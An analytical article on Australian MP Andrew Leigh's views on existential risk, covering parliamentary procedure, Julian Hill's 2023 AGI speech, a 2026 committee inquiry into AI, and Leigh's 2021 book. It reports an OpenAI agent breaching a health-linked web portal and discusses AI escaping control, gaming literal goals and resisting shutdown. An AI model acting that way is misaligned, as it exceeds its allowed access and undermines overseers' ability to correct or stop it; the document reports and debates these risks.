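# Andrew Leigh's parliamentary statements on existential risk and long-term policy

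## Leigh's offices and how the House records what members say

Andrew Leigh (born 1972) is an Australian economist and a Labor member of the House of Representatives, the lower house of the federal parliament. He has been a member since 2010 and is now Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury. In 2021 he published a book on existential risk, *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, and he has since spoken as a minister about human extinction and artificial intelligence, including in the Giblin Lecture.

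The weight of a remark by Leigh depends on where he made it and which office he held at the time. An author is solely responsible for a book, while a minister giving a lecture speaks at least partly for the government. A member's speech in the chamber becomes part of the parliament's permanent record, and rules determine who may speak, for how long and often on what subject.

### Existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

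An extinction risk is the risk that all humans die, for example from an engineered virus. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, from which recovery may still be possible. Europe recovered from the Black Death, for example, which killed perhaps a third or more of its people in the fourteenth century.

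People often use "catastrophic risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, so it is easy to read too much into political speech on the subject. A member who calls for better pandemic planning is talking about catastrophe, but may not have extinction in mind.

The best-known number in this field comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. A century is an awkward unit for politics, so it helps to convert the figure. Suppose the risk is the same every year and call it p. Humanity then gets through a hundred years with probability (1 − p)^100, and Ord's estimate makes that five in six. Solving gives p = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), which is about 0.0018, or 0.18% a year: roughly one chance in 550. Over a three-year parliamentary term it comes to about 0.55%, or one in 183. (The constant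 rate is only a device for showing the size of the number. Ord does not think the risk is the same from year to year.)

A politician who cites one in six is repeating Ord's informed opinion about the right order of magnitude, not a measured frequency, because there are no past human extinctions to count. There is some indirect evidence for natural dangers such as asteroids, since humans have survived about two thousand centuries of them, and Ord puts their combined risk at around one in ten thousand per century. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no such track record, and nearly all of his total comes from dangers that people create. He says his figures for particular risks could easily be three times too high or too low.

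### From the university to the Treasury portfolio

Leigh has degrees in arts and law from Sydney and a doctorate from Harvard. He worked as a lawyer, as associate to the High Court judge Michael Kirby and as trade adviser to the Labor senator Peter Cook. From 2004 to 2010 he was a professor of economics at the Australian National University, and in 2008 and 2009 he was also a principal adviser at the Australian Treasury.

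Andrew Leigh won the Canberra seat of Fraser on 21 August 2010. After electoral boundaries were redrawn, he moved in 2016 to Fenner, which covers the north of the Australian Capital Territory and the Jervis Bay Territory, and he has held it at every election since. The dates below come from the Parliament of Australia's official list of his posts, *Hon Dr Andrew Leigh MP*. A shadow minister is an opposition spokesperson on a portfolio, and "parliamentary secretary" is the legal name for the post that governments now call assistant minister.

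| Dates | Posts | Standing in the House |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2010 to 25 March 2013 | None in the ministry | Private member, government side |
| 25 March to 1 July 2013 | Parliamentary Secretary to the Prime Minister | Minister |
| 1 July to 18 October 2013 | None | Private member |
| 18 October 2013 to 2 June 2019 | Shadow Assistant Treasurer; Shadow Minister for Competition, with productivity, charities and trade in services added on 23 July 2016 | Private member, opposition |
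| 2 June 2019 to 23 May 2022 | Shadow Assistant Minister for Treasury and for Charities | Private member, opposition |
| 1 June 2022 to 13 May 2025 | Assistant Minister for Competition, Charities and Treasury; also for Employment from 31 May 2023 | Minister |
| Since 13 May 2025 | Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury | Minister |

The right-hand column depends on how the standing orders, the House's rules of procedure, define a private member. The version in Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1. Time limits and definitions* defines one as any member other than the Speaker or a minister, and counts parliamentary secretaries as ministers for almost every purpose. A shadow minister is therefore a private member. By this test Leigh was a private member for all but about three months of his first roughly eleven and a half years in the House, and he has not been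 one since June 2022. The 2021 book dates from his years in opposition.

### Openings to speak

The House spends most of its time on government business, mainly bills. A member who speaks on a bill must keep to its subject, except on the annual budget bill. During that bill's second reading, the main debate on a bill's principle, members may discuss public affairs in general. Each new parliament opens with a similarly broad debate, the Address in Reply, in which each member has twenty minutes to speak.

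The House also has a second debating room, the Federation Chamber, which dates from 1994 and sits at the same time as the main chamber. Every member of the House belongs to it. According to Parliament of Australia's *What is the Federation Chamber?*, it holds no recorded votes, a single dissenting voice leaves a question unresolved, and the House must confirm whatever it decides. These limits matter little to a member who wants to get a view on the record, because the Federation Chamber still provides more speaking time.

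The table combines the speaking limits in the standing orders with the weekly timetable that the Australian House of Representatives (2025) adopted on 23 July 2025.

| Opening | Time for each speaker | When | For an assistant minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bill, second reading | 30 minutes for the mover and the opposition's lead speaker, 15 for others | During government business | Open |
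| Adjournment debate | 5 minutes | Last half hour of the House's day; Thursdays in the Federation Chamber | Open, with private members usually first |
| 90-second statements | 90 seconds | 1.30 to 2 pm daily in the House; 45 minutes on Mondays in the Federation Chamber | Closed |
| Constituency statements | 3 minutes | Federation Chamber: 30 minutes on Mondays, an hour on other sitting days | Open |
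| Grievance debate | 10 minutes | One hour on Tuesdays, Federation Chamber | Open in the rules, unused by custom |
| Private members' bills and motions | 10 minutes to present a bill; a committee allots most other times | Mondays, both chambers | Cannot sponsor; rarely speaks |
| Question time | 30 seconds for a question, 3 minutes for an answer | From 2 pm to about 3.10 pm | No regular part |
| Matter of public importance | 10 minutes for the first two speakers, 5 for others | Up to an hour, Tuesdays to Thursdays | Open |

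Under the standing orders, an assistant minister counts as a minister except in question time. The definition excludes parliamentary secretaries from the rule on questions seeking information, so members put those questions to full ministers. Opposition members therefore cannot use question time to make Leigh explain his views on extinction at the dispatch box.

Members can best raise a subject this far from the daily agenda when no rule of relevance applies. The Parliament of Australia describes the scope of the adjournment and grievance debates as practically unlimited, and members may use a 90-second statement for any topic that concerns them. A private member can also propose a motion or introduce a bill, though neither is likely to change the law. The House seldom votes on private members' motions, and only 31 of the non-government bills introduced by members and senators since 1901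 have passed, including seven from presiding officers. By April 2022, 652 such bills had been introduced in the House alone. But a motion or bill commits its sponsor to a definite text, which a five-minute speech does not.

Leigh lost several of these opportunities to speak when he became an assistant minister. Kathleen McGarry (2025), in *Ministers as private Members*, attributes this to a concern that ministers, who already control government business, will take up time meant for other members. The exception is constituency statements, which the House created in 1998 and opened to parliamentary secretaries in 1999 and full ministers in 2008, on the argument that ministers have constituents too. McGarry found that ministers used them much more in the parliament elected in 2022, though only in proportion to their numbers, and that their 2024 statements were about their electorates. The July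 2025 changes added ninety minutes a week for constituency statements, raising the weekly maximum by thirty to seventy.

Constituency statements are meant for local matters, though, so a three-minute statement is better suited to a Canberra community group than to superintelligence. Adjournment speeches leave more room, and McGarry notes that ministers increasingly give them in a private capacity. Ministers can also make formal statements in their official capacity. The Australian House of Representatives' *Procedural Digest No. 1* (2025) records that an assistant minister made one on 31 July 2025, in a period for "significant matters", to mark thirty years since the Srebrenica genocide. An assistant minister could in principle make a similar statement about catastrophic risk, but would be speaking for the government.

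If Leigh said little about long-term risk in the House while he was a private member and had every opportunity to raise it, that would be some evidence of his priorities there, but saying little after June 2022 would be much weaker evidence.

### Hansard, and what counts as a parliamentary statement

Hansard is the official record of what members say in the House and the Federation Chamber, and the parliament publishes it online. It is close to verbatim, though its editors tidy slips and repetitions without changing the substance. A separate document, the *Votes and Proceedings*, contains the minutes, which record what the House decided.

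Hansard records what a member said, whether or not the words express a personal conviction. *Andrew Leigh, former Representative*, a page on OpenAustralia, a website that republishes parliamentary speeches, lists three recent appearances from October 2026. The "former" is an error, as the same page shows him still in office. On 28 October, Leigh gave a constituency statement about Monika Mironov, a Canberra graphic designer who taught herself to sew to make a better blanket for her daughter's wheelchair. The same day, he mocked the shadow treasurer in a debate on the economy. On 29 October, he moved, in set wording, that the Public Works Committee examine a Defence project to build facilities for armoured vehicles. Only the first of these was clearly his own choice of subject.

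A parliamentary statement is one that Hansard records, whether the member made it in the House or in the Federation Chamber. Speeches at events inside Parliament House do not count. Outside bodies hold conferences in the building's halls and committee rooms, so the headings on ministerial speeches can mislead. Treasury's *The Hon Dr Andrew Leigh MP* lists an address that he gave on 30 October 2025 in the "Great Hall, Parliament House, Canberra", which was a talk about the future of cities at a Committee for Capital Cities event. Leigh's *Transcript* (2026) of a press conference on 6 November has a similar heading because he was speaking about e-bikes in Mural Hall, in the same building. He was not addressing the House on either occasion, so there was no Speaker in the chair, standing orders did not apply and other members had no right of reply.

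### What an assistant minister is free to say

Australian governments work by collective responsibility. Ministers argue in private, then publicly defend what Cabinet decides. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook* (2026), a Cabinet decision binds every member of the government, whatever their personal views and whether or not they were present when it was made. A Cabinet minister who cannot support a decision must resign from Cabinet before disowning it.

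Leigh is not in Cabinet. The law allows up to 30 ministers and 12 parliamentary secretaries, and his post counts as one of the latter. The handbook's strictest sentence, on the duty to support decisions publicly, mentions only Cabinet ministers. But the rule that decisions bind the whole government applies to him, and assistant ministers who join a Cabinet or full ministry meeting are subject to the same conventions as everyone else there. Leigh attends such meetings. In Leigh's *Transcript* (2026) of an ABC television interview on 5 December, he described a recent meeting of the full ministry, including assistant ministers, that discussed matters on the Cabinet agenda. He praised the prime minister for letting ministers "constructively disagree", which they do in private.

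A backbencher has no Cabinet decision to defend. Labor expects its members to vote with the party, but a government backbencher can call in a speech for a policy that ministers have not adopted, and the press will report it as one member's opinion. Shadow ministers have to stay roughly in line with their colleagues, and people will treat what they say about their own portfolios as party policy. But they do not speak for the government, and an opposition has fewer settled positions to contradict. Existential risk was outside Leigh's portfolio before 2022, so he could say more or less what he liked about it.

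The convention stops an assistant minister from dissenting from government decisions, but leaves him free to express views on other matters. Leigh could say that he thinks the chance of extinction this century is one in six, or one in sixty, without contradicting Cabinet, which does not decide such questions. Calling for a particular AI law that the government had rejected would breach the convention. His comments on Labor's factions give some evidence of how far he will go within those limits. According to Public Accountant's *Andrew Leigh*, he belongs to neither of the party's two big factions, Left and Right, which share out most places in the ministry. In 2023, while an assistant minister, he gave a speech that called their "duopoly" unhealthy.

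## What Leigh has said in the House of Representatives

Leigh is not known to have given a speech in the House about existential risk. He did not mention the subject in his first speech in 2010, and web searches find no later House speech by him on existential risk or the dangers of AI. These searches do not cover the full text of Hansard, so he may well have mentioned it in passing. He has said much more outside parliament, including in a lecture on 21 May 2026 about risks that could permanently end humanity, published by the Australian Treasury (2026). The fullest known discussion of the subject in the House came from a Labor colleague, Julian Hill.

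### The first speech, 18 October 2010

Leigh gave his first speech at 4.09 pm on 18 October 2010, eight weeks after winning the seat of Fraser. He spoke for about 22 minutes in the main chamber as a government backbencher. New members usually make these speeches during the Address in Reply, a wide-ranging debate, and by convention nobody interrupts them. His choice of subjects is therefore a fair guide to what he cared about at the time.

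*Andrew Leigh (ALP-Fraser)*, the Hansard text of the speech, is mostly about Canberra, schooling, inequality and the Labor Party. Leigh called good schools the best vaccine against poverty anyone has developed. He worried that inequality was pushing Australians into separate suburbs and eroding their sense of shared purpose. He wanted respect for human rights and a passion for raising living standards to guide Australia's soldiers, diplomats, aid workers and trade negotiators. He did not mention AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or human extinction, and he mentioned the Second World War only as background to Australia's part in creating the United Nations.

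He took a long view of a kind when he credited generations of planners with the far-sighted decisions that left Canberra's hills largely undeveloped. He did so again later, when he described Australia as an unfinished project that joins its past, present and future people, with those alive today as its "custodians". He said they have a duty to see that the project is "advanced and continued" while it is in their hands.

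Toby Ord makes a related appeal in *The Precipice*, using Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn to argue for protecting humanity's future. But Leigh was talking about a nation and did not suggest that anything might end it, so it would be a stretch to treat the passage as an early statement on existential risk.

Leigh mainly asked for "modest reformers willing to try new solutions" who would then check whether those solutions worked. His model was the US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who started by assuming that any given social policy would have no measurable effect. Leigh promised to say more in parliament about randomised trials, which assign a policy to some people by lot and compare them with the rest.

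Moynihan's standard is hard to apply to extinction risk. A trial can show whether a reading program works because many children can take part and the results arrive within a few years, but nobody can run a trial of measures against an event that could happen only once. Anyone who holds to the standard needs another reason to fund those measures, such as an estimate of how likely the event is and how much people would lose.

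The speech does anticipate the other half of the 2021 book, on extreme politics, in which Leigh objects to populism. He told the House in 2010 that Australian politics is "not a war between good parties and evil parties". He blamed voters' disenchantment with politicians partly on a tendency to oversimplify problems and oversell solutions.

Leigh's account of his priorities fits the speech. In an article for the Lowy Institute about his new book, he wrote that existential risk "didn't loom large on my radar" when he entered parliament, because he was concerned with people's quality of life. He had joined anti-nuclear rallies as a teenager and argued for action on climate change as an adult, but he came to see catastrophic risk as a vital issue only at some point in the eleven years before the book.

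### From 2010 to 2026

Leigh had little time left to speak freely after the book came out in November 2021, near the end of the parliament. On 23 November, Anthony Albanese, then leader of the opposition, told the House that six more sitting days remained that year (Hansard, 2021). The general election followed on 21 May 2022, and Leigh became an assistant minister eleven days later. This short window explains at best part of why there is no known speech, since he could have raised the subject while he was still writing, and an adjournment speech takes only five minutes.

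Searches turned up no full speech by Leigh on human extinction. This is decent evidence that he did not give one, because he has written a book on the subject and such a speech would probably have drawn some press coverage or at least ended up on a website. A sentence about nuclear weapons in a speech on something else would leave no such trace, so he may have made brief remarks that the searches missed.

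A remark about catastrophic risk could appear in many places in Hansard. OpenAustralia counts 59 debates in which Leigh spoke in the year to mid-November 2026, which is below average for the House. At that rate he would have spoken in more than 900 since 2010. The Hansard file for 23 November 2021 alone runs to about 529,000 characters, including formatting code. The three debates from late October 2026 did not concern catastrophic risk. Such a remark is most likely in debates on climate targets, pandemic preparedness, wellbeing measurement, scams and the intergenerational report, in which Treasury projects the economy and the budget forty years ahead.

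### Julian Hill on artificial general intelligence

On 6 February 2023 Julian Hill, a Labor backbencher from Melbourne, gave the House a long speech on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He seems to have been speaking in the Address in Reply, the debate that responds to the Governor-General's speech, since he referred to that speech. Leigh was an assistant minister by then.

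Hill began by reading out two passages, one on students who cheat with AI and one on the benefits and risks of AGI, and revealed after each that ChatGPT had written it. The chatbot had been released about ten weeks earlier, and the Taipei Times (2023) reported that this was believed to be the first speech in the Australian parliament partly written by ChatGPT. The generated passage on AGI listed the conventional worries of job losses, biased decisions, cyberattacks and disinformation. The claims about catastrophe came from Hill, who told the House that he had spent the summer talking with leading researchers and was drawing on an article by Wim Naudé and Otto Barten.

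Hill (2023) sorted the plausible risks into disruptive, catastrophic and existential. He defined existential risks much as specialists do, and conceded that the word "existential" "sounds and is inherently alarmist".

Leigh argued that an AI more intelligent than people could do great harm if its goals differed from theirs. Researchers increasingly feared that humans would be unable to control such a system, or that someone malicious would use it for mass destruction. Controlling it would require many countries to act together, and comparable efforts on nuclear weapons and climate change had taken decades. He concluded that governments should begin at once, even though nobody knew when, or whether, AGI would arrive.

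This is an argument about lead times, and it can work even if disaster is fairly unlikely. If a treaty takes thirty years to negotiate, a government that waits for certainty has probably waited too long. One could object that nobody can write good rules for a technology that does not exist yet. But Hill was not asking for rules. He suggested several ways to study the subject:

- a white paper
- an expert or parliamentary inquiry
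- a commission like the one on climate change
- an international collaboration that Australia would lead
- some combination of these.

He wanted the work to begin during that parliament, preferably in 2023. An inquiry costs little, and its findings would be useful even if AGI turned out to be far off.

The middle of the speech makes a weaker case about extinction. Hill listed benefits and risks in about ten policy areas. One of his examples describes a machine pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended, in which a health system calculates that the best course is to eliminate the sick and the old. But other harms he listed, such as hackers seizing a network of driverless vehicles or radical groups spreading deepfakes, could happen without AGI. Most of the harms on his list would be serious and a few would be catastrophic, but humanity could recover from nearly all of them.

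Hill followed up with a motion on AI, which the Federation Chamber debated on 19 June 2023. Speaking for the opposition, Jenny Ware (*Federation Chamber*, 2023) agreed with most of what he had said, particularly that parliamentarians must do more, and ranked AI with the Industrial Revolution. Evidently a Labor member could raise the subject without starting a party fight or embarrassing the government. In February, Hill had been careful not to offend the government, telling the House that his call for action was not a criticism, since no government had got AI right.

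Comparing Leigh with Hill is only partly fair. Hill was free to speak as a backbencher, and his audience had just discovered ChatGPT. Leigh, as an assistant minister, could hardly have publicly pressed his own government for an inquiry. He could have given much the same speech in opposition, and he had a book's worth of material for it. But in 2021 far fewer members would have seen why AI deserved a twenty-minute speech in the House.

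### Sophie Scamps and future generations

In early 2025 Sophie Scamps, an independent who represents Sydney's northern beaches, introduced the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill as a private member's bill. It would have required the government to consider the interests of future generations and created an independent commissioner to speak for them. The bill lapsed when that parliament ended, before the May election.

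Wales has had a similar law since 2015, and its commissioner can advise public bodies and review their work but cannot overrule ministers. An office like this gives some weight to the interests of people who cannot vote, on anything from public debt to housing. It would do something about extinction risk only if the commissioner chose to take up the subject.

In *Seconding PMB on climate adaptation*, a later speech supporting a different private member's bill, Scamps blamed two flaws in political decision-making: departments work in isolation and undermine one another's goals, and nobody has a long-term vision. She thought the most important part of the climate bill was its requirement that all new bills be compatible with adapting to climate change. She also complained that climate risk had not been on the agenda of the government's productivity roundtable a week earlier.

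She called climate change an "existential threat" and cited a Deloitte Access Economics figure that extreme weather already costs the economy more than $38 billion a year. That is about 1.4% of Australia's annual output, which is a heavy cost, but a country can recover from it. The figure does not show a risk to humanity's survival, though she may have been thinking of what the climate could become.

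Leigh was an assistant minister throughout this period, so if he did not take part in the debate on the future generations bill, that would not indicate his opinion of the idea.

### The 2026 joint committee on AI

Members had been asking for permanent parliamentary oversight of AI for some time before they got a temporary form of it. In early 2025, the committee that audits public spending recommended a statutory joint committee on AI and emerging technologies, according to Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*. The audit committee's chair, Linda Burney, warned that AI could soon outpace the government's ability to control its use.

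In August 2026, parliament set up a joint select committee, which draws members from both houses for a single inquiry. The opposition had proposed it, and the shadow ministers for industry and home affairs, Andrew Hastie and Jonno Duniam, announced it in *Joint Statement*. According to the Liberal Party's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, its scope included national security, productivity, living standards, data sovereignty and whether existing laws were adequate.

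Much of the committee's work soon focused on an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to the healthcare system. The breach did not become public until September. The committee called in the companies, and The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as sending representatives in early October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the evidence of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised again and said that new monitoring would let staff stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

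In 2023 Hill worried whether people could control AI at all. In October 2026 a company executive explained to parliamentarians how staff would halt a model that broke its limits. The harm was far smaller than anything Hill feared, but both cases involve the same problem of an AI system acting outside the limits its developers set.

On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese, now prime minister, with early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts could shorten delays like the one that kept the June breach quiet for about three months, if the companies let them see enough. The committee also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

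*‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that one senator worried about political interference after an accusation that the government had vetted the letter. If the accusation is right, the letter is weaker evidence of what the committee's members themselves wanted. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* that it was disappointing that the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, Duniam, the deputy chair, demanded to know why he had not sent the committee the questions himself.

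On 10 November, before the inquiry finished, the prime minister announced mandatory safety and security protections for AI, and the government proposed a safety regulator. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* linked the proposal to the breach of the health portal. The inquiry's final report came out later that month with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists among them the regulator, a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI, payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and earlier consultation with workers.

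Ministers do not normally sit on inquiries like this one, so we could infer little about Leigh from his absence from its hearings. But the government's announcement does change what he can say in the House. An assistant minister who called there for an AI safety regulator before November would have been advocating a policy Cabinet had not yet adopted, whereas Leigh would now be defending Cabinet's policy.

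## The case in his 2021 book and in interviews about it

Leigh was still in opposition when MIT Press published his book on existential risk, *What's the worst that could happen?*, in November 2021. The book covers pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, then turns to populism about halfway through. He thinks democracies spend too little on preventing disasters that could end humanity, and that populists make those disasters more likely. He defended the argument in interviews over the next few months, the longest of which was with the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* in March 2022.

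### The risks and their odds

Leigh takes most of his odds from Toby Ord, including the one-in-six total for the coming century. The table lists the figures for particular risks, either as Leigh gave them to Carroll or as Gareth Evans, a former Labor foreign minister, reported them in *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (Australian Book Review, 2022).

| Risk | Odds this century | What Leigh proposes |
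|---|---|---|
| AI that escapes human control | 1 in 10 | Design principles, an international panel, eventually a treaty |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Screening of DNA orders, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, limits on publishing dangerous research |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Missiles off hair-trigger alert, no first use, fewer warheads |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Lower emissions, help for developing countries to grow cleanly |
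| Asteroid impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tracking and deflection, which he thinks governments already do fairly well |

Evans complained that readers would not see how the separate odds make one in six. The five risks in the table combine to about 13%, and most of the rest of Ord's total comes from other human-made dangers, including technologies nobody has foreseen. AI alone makes up more than half of Ord's total. Leigh also called AI the most worrying risk on his own estimate, though when Carroll asked for his top three, he named AI, nuclear war and bioterrorism. He adds a danger that Ord ranks lower, widespread authoritarian rule, which surveillance technology would make hard to overthrow.

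Leigh hesitated longest over including climate change among the risks. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman persuaded him by arguing that there might be a one in ten chance of 6°C of warming and a one in a hundred chance of 10°C. Leigh then described how a runaway greenhouse effect stripped Venus of its water. Carroll objected that this took millions of years and hundreds of degrees, and Leigh agreed that the probability was very low. Weitzman's figures are much better evidence for a risk of catastrophe than for a risk of extinction.

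Carroll also asked how anybody could put a number on the risk of nuclear war. Leigh called the estimates "heavily back of the envelope" and said they were meant to give the order of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the one-in-six figure. It doesn't justify the claim, used to market the 2024 paperback of Leigh's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, that Americans are fifteen times more likely to die in a catastrophe than in a car crash, because that claim treats Ord's judgement and a count of road deaths as the same kind of number.

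### Why politics buys too little insurance

Leigh's favourite comparison for reducing existential risk is home insurance. People insure their houses against fire because a fire would ruin them, even though it probably won't happen, but few insure their phones against loss. In an interview that Global Geneva reported in late 2021, he said that much of politics is about the equivalent of lost phones. Elections reward politicians for attending to what voters can see now, and most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction have not been born.

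Reviewing the book in *Welcome to the Titanic*, the political scientist 't Hart (2021) raises a further problem of credit and blame, since a politician who prevents a disaster has nothing to point to afterwards. For example, governments spent heavily to stop the "Y2K" bug from crashing computers at the turn of the millennium. When little went wrong, much of the public concluded that the money had been wasted.

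Asteroids are an exception, since the United States has spent money on them with support from both parties. Leigh gives some of the credit to two 1998 films, *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*, though he conceded to Carroll that dozens of other disaster films had no such effect. NASA's test of deflecting an asteroid cost $330 million. ProMED, a network through which doctors report unusual outbreaks, ran on about $1 million a year, and Leigh said that the Biological Weapons Convention had a smaller monitoring budget than a typical McDonald's. Yet by his figures, an engineered pandemic is over 30,000 times more likely than an asteroid to end humanity. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because governments also spend billions on public health, but it still suggests that spending depends more on how easily people can picture a risk than on how likely it is.

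Leigh's second argument is about how economists value the future. They usually discount later benefits by some percentage a year. At 5%, a benefit 500 years away is divided by 1.05^500, or about 39 billion, so one life today outweighs the lives of everyone on Earth five centuries from now. By the same calculation, Christopher Columbus is worth more than all eight billion people alive today. Leigh finds this absurd and concludes that a future life should count for as much as a present one. Carroll replied that later generations might easily fix problems that look hard now. Leigh accepted that as a reason to choose different actions today, but not as a reason to value future people less.

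### How populism is supposed to raise the risks

Leigh describes populism as politics framed as a fight between a pure people and a vile elite. He wrote for the Lowy Institute that the number of populist leaders in office worldwide had quintupled since 1990. He argues that dealing with long-term threats takes good science, working institutions, international engagement and a degree of calm, and that populists attack all four. He also argues that populists use up attention, and in the interview that Global Geneva reported, he said that nobody in a bar fight thinks about their retirement fund.

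Leigh says that populists' scorn for experts made the Covid-19 pandemic much worse. He also cites Donald Trump, who pulled the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement, and did not support a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI. Leigh told The Canberra Times that One Nation and the United Australia Party, two small right-wing Australian parties, were undermining public health during the pandemic.

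Evans thought this link was the book's most original contribution and that Leigh developed it "very persuasively". The examples show populists doing things that plausibly raised risks. Whether populism was the cause depends on what other leaders would have done in their place, and the record on that is mixed. Republicans in Congress opposed the Iran deal in 2015, before Trump held office. George W. Bush, hardly a populist in Leigh's sense, rejected the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001. Belgium had one of the world's highest recorded Covid death rates in 2020 under conventional coalition governments.

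Some of the evidence that complicates Leigh's argument about populism comes from Leigh himself. He told Carroll that only a handful of countries had climate policies consistent with 2°C of warming, and that even the European Union only came close. He blamed resistance to nuclear disarmament on hawks in the military establishment. His best example of biological risk doesn't involve populists. Researchers at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered online, for about $100,000 in six months. The journal *Science* rejected the paper as too dangerous, and another journal published it.

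Leigh's case rests mostly on examples. A better test would compare countries where a populist narrowly won with countries where one narrowly lost, and track what happened afterwards to treaties, health agencies and research budgets. Leigh himself counts luck among the causes of populism's rise, because some populists only just won. An economist with his enthusiasm for randomised trials would normally want a test like this before accepting a causal claim. The link between populism and existential risk looks strongest for international agreements, since a single leader can withdraw from one, and weakest for AI and biotechnology, where much of the danger comes from laboratories and great-power rivalry that would exist without populists.

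Leigh also fears that elected populists will become dictators, as Hitler did. This has happened fairly often, but a dictatorship would be an existential risk only if it were permanent and worldwide. Nationalists who despise international cooperation seem unlikely to work together to create such a regime.

### Repairing democracy

Leigh's political remedies are mostly for the United States: compulsory voting, weekend polling, independent bodies to draw electoral boundaries, ranked-choice voting and reform of the electoral college. Reviewers liked these much less than the diagnosis. 't Hart, an admirer and former colleague of Leigh's at the Australian National University, called them sensible "maintenance" and compared them to the end of *An Inconvenient Truth*, where Al Gore advises readers frightened by climate change to change their light bulbs. He contrasted Leigh with the Israeli policy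 scholar Yehezkel Dror, who wants a global directorate of technocrats with the military force to impose its decisions. Dror's proposal would at least match the scale of the threat, but it comes close to the unremovable world government that Leigh fears.

Evans made the more damaging objection. Australia has had compulsory voting, Saturday elections, independently drawn electoral boundaries and ranked ballots for decades, and he saw no sign that they had produced far-sighted government. Leigh's remarks support this, since he told Carroll that Climate Action Tracker rated Australia's climate policies as insufficient or worse. The reforms may still keep extreme parties out of power, as Evans partly granted, but keeping populists out is evidently not enough to make a government plan for the long term.

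Another fair criticism is that Leigh proposes little to address the causes he names. He traces populism to poor jobs, complacent party elites, racial fear, the pace of change and luck, but changing the voting rules would directly address hardly any of these. He seems never to have answered his reviewers on this point, though he suggested other remedies elsewhere. The Lowy Institute article calls for well-paid jobs in places hit by technological change and for education open to everyone. He told Carroll that calling out racism works fairly well, and that politicians should meet anger with the calm of the Stoics, the ancient philosophers who prized courage, prudence, justice and moderation. When Carroll asked how to spread Stoicism, he admitted that he had no good strategy and described it as a personal project for politicians. The proposals on jobs and education do answer the criticism, though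 briefly, and they would take decades to work.

In *How bad can it all be*, his former co-author Gans called the book "relentlessly pessimistic". Leigh calls himself an optimist because he thinks each danger has affordable remedies and that people who survive this period could live far better lives than ours.

### Artificial intelligence

Leigh argues that machines will probably overtake people and then keep improving. He cited a survey of AI researchers whose median guess for when AI would exceed human ability was 2061, much later than many forecasters would say now. He pointed out that chess and Go programs went from losing to humans to beating them almost every time. A system that could improve itself might widen its lead over humans even faster, and he told Information Age that it would then be "unstoppable".

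Such a machine would not have to hate anyone. Its goals could simply have nothing to do with human welfare, and Leigh gave Carroll several examples of how reasonable instructions go wrong:

- Told to make paper clips, it uses our cars and buildings as raw material. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised this one.)
- Told to maximise happiness, it puts human brains in vats and drugs their pleasure centres.
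- Told to cure cancer, it gives more people cancer so that it can get better at detecting it.

Each instruction specifies something easy to measure and leaves out nearly everything else people care about. A weak system would only produce a silly result, which its owners would notice and correct, but a very capable one might achieve the literal goal before they did so.

Carroll asked why nobody could just unplug the machine. Leigh answered with a program that had learned to play Tetris, a game that always ends in defeat, and that paused the game forever just before losing. Carroll thought this proved less than it seemed to, because evolution gave animals an instinct for self-preservation and engineers need not give one to a machine. Leigh replied that almost any strong goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot achieve anything when it is off. This is a good argument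 about a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly and understands that it can be shut down, but the Tetris program had no such understanding. The example supports Leigh by showing that a program can avoid an ending without fearing death, but pausing a game is very different from resisting an operator.

Leigh's technical remedy, which he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to build machines that are "observant, humble and altruistic". Such a machine would watch people, remain unsure about what they want and keep learning, rather than follow a complete moral code written by programmers. Leigh acknowledges that teams racing to be first may skip these precautions, especially if their governments are rivals.

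Leigh wanted governments to cooperate. He backed the Canadian and French idea of an international panel on AI, modelled on the climate change panel, and hoped that agreed principles would eventually become an enforceable treaty. He opposed weapons that kill without human control. He endorsed Bostrom's "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and told Information Age that whoever built it first should share it rather than patent it. Sharing would reduce the prize for winning a race, but it would also put a dangerous system into more hands, so it makes sense only once somebody has solved the safety problem. A panel would have been easier to set up, but panels mostly produce reports. In 2022 Leigh had no detailed plan for enforcing a treaty on companies or unwilling states.

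### The discussion with Peter Singer

In February 2025, Leigh, by then an assistant minister, discussed people not yet born with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, best known for his work on animals and global poverty. In *Should We Care About Existential Risk?*, their hosts, Sherman and Vogelman (2025), asked whether to spend limited resources on the world's poorest people or on preventing disasters that would stop countless future generations from existing.

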